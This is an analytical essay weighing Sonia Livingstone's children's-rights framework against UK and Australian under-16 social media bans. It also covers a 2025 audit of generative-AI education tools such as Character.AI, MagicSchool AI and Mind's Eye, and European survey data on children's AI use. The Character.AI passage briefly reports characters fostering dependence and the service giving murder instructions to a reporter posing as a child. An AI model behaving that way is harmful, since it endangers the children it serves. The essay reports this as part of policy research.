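The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that the harms are causal. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argued that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers since the early 2010s, and he recommended keeping children off social media until 16. He also argued that a child who leaves a platform alone loses touch with friends who stay, so each child stays because the others do, and parents give in for the same reason. A rule for everyone might solve this problem, which no family can solve alone.

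The Australian results give Haidt's argument some support. Even under a poorly enforced ban, fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with others. These changes in attitude are modest, but they are the kind his argument predicts.

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the umbrella body for the UK's medical colleges, told the government's consultation that social media ranked alongside smoking as a danger to children. Buckingham (2026) cites this claim in *Ten arguments against a social media ban* as an example of how foolish the debate had become. The comparison is apt in that both industries profit from habits that are hard to break, but it fails in another respect because a cigarette gives a child nothing like news, friends or help with homework.

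Bans for under-16s also have public support. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that nine in ten parents in the consultation backed one, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these figures may overstate support, but YouGov polling also found that over 70% of adults across the US, Europe and the UK favoured a ban. In Australia, about two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions both before they began and three months later.

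Supporters of bans can also use Livingstone's framework. They can argue that protection is a right, that under the 2024 report it can prevail over exploitation, and that children are harmed while researchers debate causes. Burnham made a similar argument when he said the government was putting children "before the profits of tech giants".

### Livingstone's reply and her four questions

Livingstone (2026) responded to the campaign for a UK ban just after the Lords vote, arguing in *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban for children* that there was plenty of evidence both for and against children's use of social media, but none that bans improve their lives. She thought a ban would cut children off from benefits and might push some towards riskier sites, and that vulnerable children would be the most exposed to both effects. It would also leave the platforms' business model unchanged.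 She preferred better design, enforcement of the existing Online Safety Act and new rules where needed, and advised waiting for Australia's results.

She was right that evidence was lacking, but this proved little because the first national ban was only six weeks old. Her preferred alternative, making platforms redesign their services, depends on enforcement, and she reported widespread concern that Ofcom was failing to enforce the existing act. A government that cannot make platforms redesign their services may also struggle to make them check ages, so weak enforcement doesn't favour either policy.

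The rest of the article turns on four practical questions, and the UK has since answered some of them better than others.

Livingstone complained that under Australia's under-16 ban, children could still watch TikTok and YouTube without signing in, and that gaming platforms seemed to be exempt. The UK government has promised further regulations by May 2027 to stop companies from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. It also plans to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games. These measures largely address her complaints, although the first would also remove some of the access that children would otherwise have kept.

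The usual minimum age for social media is 13, which Livingstone said fits both the evidence that risk peaks in the early teens and the UK's Gillick principle, under which a child who understands enough can consent to medical treatment. Older teenagers have a stronger claim to take part in public life online, and the UK was debating whether to let them vote at 16. Burnham and his culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, gave no reason in their statements for choosing 16 rather than 14 or 15. The plan eases restrictions gradually from 16, with overnight curfews that 16- and 17-year-olds can switch off. But it treats a 15-year-old the same as a ten-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with children's evolving capacities.

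Livingstone wrote that none of the 61 age-assurance methods Australia had tested was free of problems. In the UK, 82% of children aged 10 to 12 were using social media despite the minimum age of 13. The UK now requires "highly effective" age checks, and Ofcom will set out which methods qualify. Many adults will be able to skip the checks, for example because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. Australia's experience suggests that the first problem is getting platforms to check at all. Better enforcement could solve that, but it would also expose more people to errors and requests for personal data.

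Livingstone called it elitist to tell children to play in nature or read quietly at home instead of using social media, when many have little space or money. The government points to £450 million for youth services, 1,000 new youth workers and up to 250 youth hubs. That is a serious response, though a youth club does not replace an online group for a child with a rare illness.

### What European children said

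Livingstone's later evidence comes from a survey of 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries, which she wrote up with two colleagues. EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* reports that 33% of the children said age restrictions would make them feel safer online, while 45% disagreed. Only 48% said they felt safe online.

LSE's news page *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) overstated one result. It says that "a majority" agreed that a ban would limit their freedom and rights, but the figures it gives, 19% who somewhat agreed and 26% who strongly agreed, add up to only 45%.

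The researchers say their survey cannot show whether social media harms children. It recorded what children had seen and how they felt at the time, so it cannot separate a platform's effects from the troubles that may have led a child to use it. Children from poorer homes, for instance, were more likely to look online for mental health information, and twice as likely to seek new contacts or share information where strangers could see it. A ban could therefore remove both a source of help and a source of danger for the same children.

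EU Kids Online also accepts that effective bans might reduce some risks for some younger children, while also taking away important opportunities. This position is more qualified than the headline on LSE's page suggests, and it is compatible with an age limit lower than 16. The children's answers don't contradict the UK consultation, because a teenager can support keeping younger children off some platforms without expecting to feel safer.

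### Whether the bans would pass the procedure

The 2024 report does not rule out a ban. A government could conclude that under-16s should wait to use social media after consulting children, reviewing the evidence and openly weighing their rights, but neither country has fully taken these steps.

The UK asked young people for their views, but it announced its ban in June 2026, a month before eSafety published the first results of its evaluation. The exemptions for messaging and education show that ministers considered what children would lose. In their public statements, however, Burnham and Nandy did not explain why the remaining losses, such as a 15-year-old's chance to post about politics, were worth accepting.

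Australia does better on accountability. It publishes its evaluation even when the results are awkward, and the law requires a review within two years. It does worse on hearing children. eSafety measured parents' support for the ban before and after it began, but left children's support to later surveys. Children have also found it hard to challenge the law in court. Two 15-year-olds from Sydney joined the Digital Freedom Project's case as plaintiffs, but were removed over concerns that they could be liable for legal costs if it failed.

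## Applying the balance to generative AI used by children

An age limit on social media accounts does not cover much of children's use of generative AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in reply to a user, and children often encounter it in products they already use, such as search engines and messaging apps. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) quotes a teenager in Serbia who first used it when an update added a chatbot to Snapchat. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. Livingstone's work on these products is mostly about how companies should design them and how outsiders can check the result.

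### Child rights by design

Child rights by design means building children's full range of rights into a product from the start. Livingstone and Pothong's *Child Rights by Design* (2023) turned the idea into guidance for people who make digital products. Their *Embedding children's rights in the digital environment* lists the everyday dilemmas designers had described to them: how to consult children, serve different age groups, balance protection with participation, and know when they had got it right.

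The guidance has 11 principles. The table sorts them by the kind of right each mainly serves and applies them to an imaginary homework chatbot.

| Mainly serves | Principles | On a homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Privacy, safety, wellbeing, agency | Advertisers get no data from pupils' questions, and the chatbot does not urge a tired child to keep chatting |
| Provision | Development | It explains how to do a sum as well as giving the answer |
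| Participation | Consultation, participation | Children help to test it, and can ask it about the news |
| All three | Equity and diversity, best interests, age appropriateness, responsibility | It works well in the child's own language, and the company assesses its effects on children's rights before launch |

The checklist in 5Rights Foundation's *Child Rights by Design* treats agency largely as a matter of removing compulsive and exploitative features, so agency can be grouped under protection.

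The best interests principle is harder to apply. In *Principle 2*, Livingstone, Stoilova and Rahali (2023) call it a balancing act and ask companies to give children's wellbeing and development "at least equal consideration" to business interests. They also write that children's best interests have high priority, which is a stricter standard, since equal consideration would let a company compromise between the two. Under either standard, a designer can only take children's interests into account, while the state makes any formal determination of best interests, according to the 2024 report on the subject.

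### The 2025 audit

A child rights audit checks a product's design, terms and data practices against the articles of the Convention. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025), in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, audited five tools that children or teachers in the UK use for learning:

- **Character.AI**, where users chat with AI characters, some of which imitate real people
- **Grammarly**, a writing assistant that also offers to detect text written by AI
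- **MagicSchool AI**, a platform with more than 80 tools for teachers and 50 for pupils
- **Microsoft Copilot**, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software
- **Mind's Eye**, an image generator for disabled people

The researchers worked through each product, compared the company's marketing with its privacy policy and terms, and looked for hidden trackers with the browser tool Ghostery. They did this between December 2024 and February 2025, and again in August 2025. They also consulted 16 experts and held a workshop with 14- to 21-year-olds from a 5Rights youth network.

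Atabey and colleagues call their results indicative. Nobody keeps an authoritative list of the technology in UK schools, so they could not draw a representative sample, and Ghostery reveals little about what happens inside an app. They did not measure any child's learning or well-being. The 5Rights Foundation paid for the research. The press release came out a week before the House of Lords was due to debate amendments on classroom technology, including some tabled by Kidron, the charity's honorary president.

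The audit rates each tool on 18 articles or pairs of articles, which makes 90 ratings. Only four are clearly positive. Mind's Eye has three of these, for freedom of expression, play and disabled children's rights, and Grammarly has one, for freedom of expression. Another 28 ratings are for rights that are unrealised or infringed, and 23 are cautionary. For the remaining 35, the researchers lacked the evidence to decide. All five tools failed on privacy, commercial exploitation, remedies and children's knowledge of their rights.

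The most convincing findings are specific and can be checked by others. Digital Futures for Children's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025) reports that MagicSchool AI switched on tracking cookies by default, including trackers from adult websites, for users as young as 12. MagicSchool's chatbot could give American helpline numbers to a British child who reported bullying or suicidal thoughts. Advertising trackers started running when a child opened Copilot.

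Some of the broader claims go further than the evidence. Atabey and colleagues write that the companies largely excluded children's perspectives when designing the tools, yet they rate the right to be heard as "not enough evidence" for all five. The press release names Grammarly and Character.AI as apps on which adult-site advertisers track children, but gives details only for MagicSchool AI. It also calls all five tools widely used in education, while the audit describes the evidence for Character.AI's use there as mainly anecdotal.

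The same researchers then compared the tools with the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, the data protection regulator's 15 standards for online services children are likely to use. They report in *(Un)fairness by design*, published in MediaLaws, that no tool fully conformed. They argue that fair use of data should mean more than avoiding harm, because pupils can hardly refuse a tool their school has chosen. They say companies should therefore have to show that their designs actively serve children's interests.

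The follow-up also softens some earlier verdicts. In 2025 the researchers marked all five tools as violating the standard on location data, but in a newer table, labelled work in progress, they found too little public information to judge any of them. Some of the original "violations" are therefore better read as unanswered questions. The audit has still influenced policy. 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* reports that it was one of only four pieces of evidence behind the Scottish Government's assessment of how AI in schools affects children's rights.

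The researchers invited corrections and promised to update the report if companies changed their practices. In October 2025, after the report came out, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

### Two of the tools in detail

Mind's Eye shows how a product can serve provision and participation rights well while neglecting protection. A child who cannot hold a pencil or type picks words by looking at them or pressing a switch, and the software turns the words into a picture. This lets the child join in an art lesson and express ideas that might otherwise stay private. In a Scottish study that Atabey and colleagues cite, teenagers with complex needs used the software to explore who they are and how others see them.

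Smartbox's tool doesn't always work. One child who wanted the word "kick", as in kicking a ball, was offered only "kill" or "kiss" and lost enthusiasm. A neutral prompt produced pictures of sad, white children. Smartbox also shares children's data with related companies in the US and the EU without explaining why it needs to.

Nothing in the audit suggests that the pictures depend on this sharing. Smartbox could presumably stop it, or justify it and let families refuse, without the children losing anything. The rights do not really conflict here, so the case calls for better design and enforcement of data protection law rather than a best interests determination.

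Children's rights are harder to balance on Character.AI. Children use it to invent characters, write stories together and practise languages, and a pupil studying *The Great Gatsby* can talk to Daisy, one of its characters. Some also use it to cope with loneliness or exam stress. But the characters sometimes give wrong information, and their imitation of empathy can lead children to become attached to them, stay too long and reveal too much. The audit cites a lawsuit that followed a teenager's suicide, and a newspaper investigation in which the service gave instructions for murder to a reporter posing as a child.

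In this product, a character that replies as if it cared improves role-play but also makes dependence more likely, so removing that danger would also remove some of the fun. Atabey and colleagues acknowledge that excluding children limits their freedom of expression. They cite the Committee's rule that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, but do not decide whether exclusion would meet that test.

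By Livingstone's criteria, Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s is defensible but incomplete. The 2024 report leans towards protection when a company is exploiting children, and according to the audit, Character.AI may be doing so. But under the report, protection should also take the least burdensome form, and this rule restricts a 17-year-old writing fantasy stories as much as a lonely 13-year-old. Shorter sessions, or characters that do not profess affection, might have protected children with fewer restrictions, although the audit contains no evidence that they would have worked. Character.AI also made the decision itself while facing lawsuits, whereas the 2024 report would leave it to a public body that had consulted children.

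### What children report about using AI

The largest European study of the subject is EU Kids Online (2026), *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*. It covers 20 countries. The researchers surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries. Livingstone helped to design the questionnaire and the interviews. About seven in ten children had used generative AI in the previous month. According to UNRIC, the figure ranged from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria.

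Most used generative AI for schoolwork and other practical tasks. Only 15% had asked it for advice on health and fitness or shared their worries with it. Some interviewees had it do all their homework, while others limited their use because they feared losing skills or felt they were cheating. Children from better-off homes were more likely to use it.

Mariya Stoilova, who co-wrote the report, said that children were asking for "not bans, but guidance, skills and safeguards". That is a fair summary of what many interviewees wanted, but the researchers interviewed only children who used generative AI at least occasionally. Children who avoid it altogether might be more willing to see restrictions.

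*Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025) covered Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. Researchers interviewed 15 users aged 13 to 17 in each country between January and March 2025, according to Digital Futures for Children. Sixty interviews cannot show how common an experience is, but they reveal problems that a European study might miss.

LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) reports that these children also used AI for homework, writing, entertainment and sometimes emotional support, usually without adult supervision. Most relied on free versions, which had weaker safeguards and collected more data, so poorer children had less privacy. Manisha, a 16-year-old in India, said people were putting "an inordinate amount of trust" in technology companies.

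Media and Learning's *RIGHTS.AI research project* reports that children in Thailand noticed they got worse answers from generative AI in Thai than in English. Some European children had the same problem with their own languages. A Thai pupil therefore gets less help with homework than an English-speaking one using the same product. This is a failure of provision that a policy concerned only with safety would miss.

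### Whether AI helps children learn

According to the 2025 press release, generative AI was spreading through education "in advance of any independent evidence of its learning benefits". But in the audit itself, Atabey and colleagues cite independent research that supports Grammarly's claim to help people learning a new language, and other studies that found it useful for pupils writing in English as a second language.

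Pupils may write more accurately with the software's help without learning to write, though, so a school would want to know how well they write once it is switched off.

Atabey and colleagues report that evidence on AI in schools generally suggests benefits mainly when teachers carefully guide its use. England's Department for Education, whose guidance they quote, acknowledges having limited evidence on how AI affects pupils' development and results. Livingstone told UNRIC in 2026 that AI-assisted learning had been shown to overcome disadvantages linked to some disabilities and special needs, but she wanted more research.

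The press release therefore exaggerated by implying that there was no independent evidence. The audit's wording, that evidence of educational benefits is scarce, is easier to defend because the researchers found little peer-reviewed work on any of the five tools.

### The advice for under-fives

In March 2026 the UK government published guidance on screen use for children under five. It advises parents to keep chatbots, AI toys and other AI products away from these children, even products designed for their age group, until researchers know more. UNRIC reports that Livingstone sat on the scientific review panel, but this does not mean she endorsed everything in the guidance.

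Two months earlier, she had opposed a social media ban for under-16s partly because nobody had shown that bans improve children's lives. In the advice for under-fives, a lack of evidence is a reason for restriction. The two positions are compatible, mainly because of children's evolving capacities. A three-year-old cannot judge what a talking toy does with a recording, and has little need for a chatbot to take part in public life. A 15-year-old who loses a social media account may lose contact with friends, access to news and a way to express political views. The advice also leaves the decision to parents, whereas a ban would remove that choice.

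In General comment No. 25, the Committee also supports caution, asking states to pay specific attention to technology in the earliest years and saying that precautions may be necessary, depending on the technology's design, purpose and use. Advice against every AI toy, including those designed for the age group, fits poorly with that condition. The condition matters most for disabled children. A four-year-old who cannot speak might gain far more from an AI communication aid than another child would from a talking toy, so Livingstone's approach would require an exception for assistive tools.

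Livingstone told UNRIC that young children would benefit from social interaction, exercise and play. She has objected to the social media ban on the grounds that recommending such alternatives is elitist. That objection applies less to under-fives, because a toy without AI is an inexpensive substitute for an AI toy. But a parent working long hours may find the advice hard to follow.

Another weakness is that the restriction could last for an entire childhood if parents must wait for answers about long-term effects. Livingstone has asked whether talking to AI companions changes children's idea of what a human is, and whether it could damage their mental health in ways that appear only after 10 or 20 years. On her terms, age and uncertainty together can justify a temporary restriction, provided that somebody pays for the research and sets a date to review the restriction. Uncertainty alone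 would justify too much, since it could also be a reason to keep a 17-year-old away from AI.

### From default protections to parental controls

The largest platforms are also asking more of parents. In May 2026, Livingstone's centre and 5Rights published a report by Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), researchers counted 108 changes to children's safety and privacy on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, the most common type of change was tools that users must operate themselves, such as parental controls. Between 2017 and 2024, the most common type at those companies was default protections, such as private accounts for teenagers.

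Wood argues that this shifts responsibility for safety to the child. However, the count includes only new changes, and a company that has already made teenagers' accounts private cannot introduce that protection again. The trend may therefore partly reflect existing defaults rather than a retreat from them.

The shift would still matter to children's rights. A private account protects a child even if the parents are absent or do not understand the app. A parental control works only if parents use it, and it may let them see what the child would rather keep private. Parents already seem to be replacing conversation with software. *The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study* (EU Kids Online, 2026) found that half of the children said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in 2020, and that parents were relying more on technical controls.

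Wood's report also warns that gaps in regulation leave AI companies to set their own standards for chatbots. It recommends explicitly extending the Online Safety Act to chatbots and making companies test high-risk services for child safety before launch. These tests would probably have caught MagicSchool AI's American helpline numbers, but not the poor answers in Thai. To meet Livingstone's standard, the tests would have to cover provision and participation as well as safety.

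### Livingstone on the UN's AI panel

The UN chose the members of its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel has seven working groups, and Livingstone's covers human rights, information and democracy. The panel planned to prepare its first report for the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026.

She told UNRIC that she wanted to bring children's rights to the panel's work and to consult children around the world in ways that were "significant and consequential". She described AI-generated sexual abuse images and apps that create fake nude pictures as among the most shocking harms, and criticised AI companies for taking children's data without consent. But she had not seen a decline in young people's critical thinking, let alone one caused by AI. She called AI tools promising but was not yet willing to call them beneficial.

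More than 1,100 children from 49 countries contributed to 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, a consultation to inform a separate UN process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
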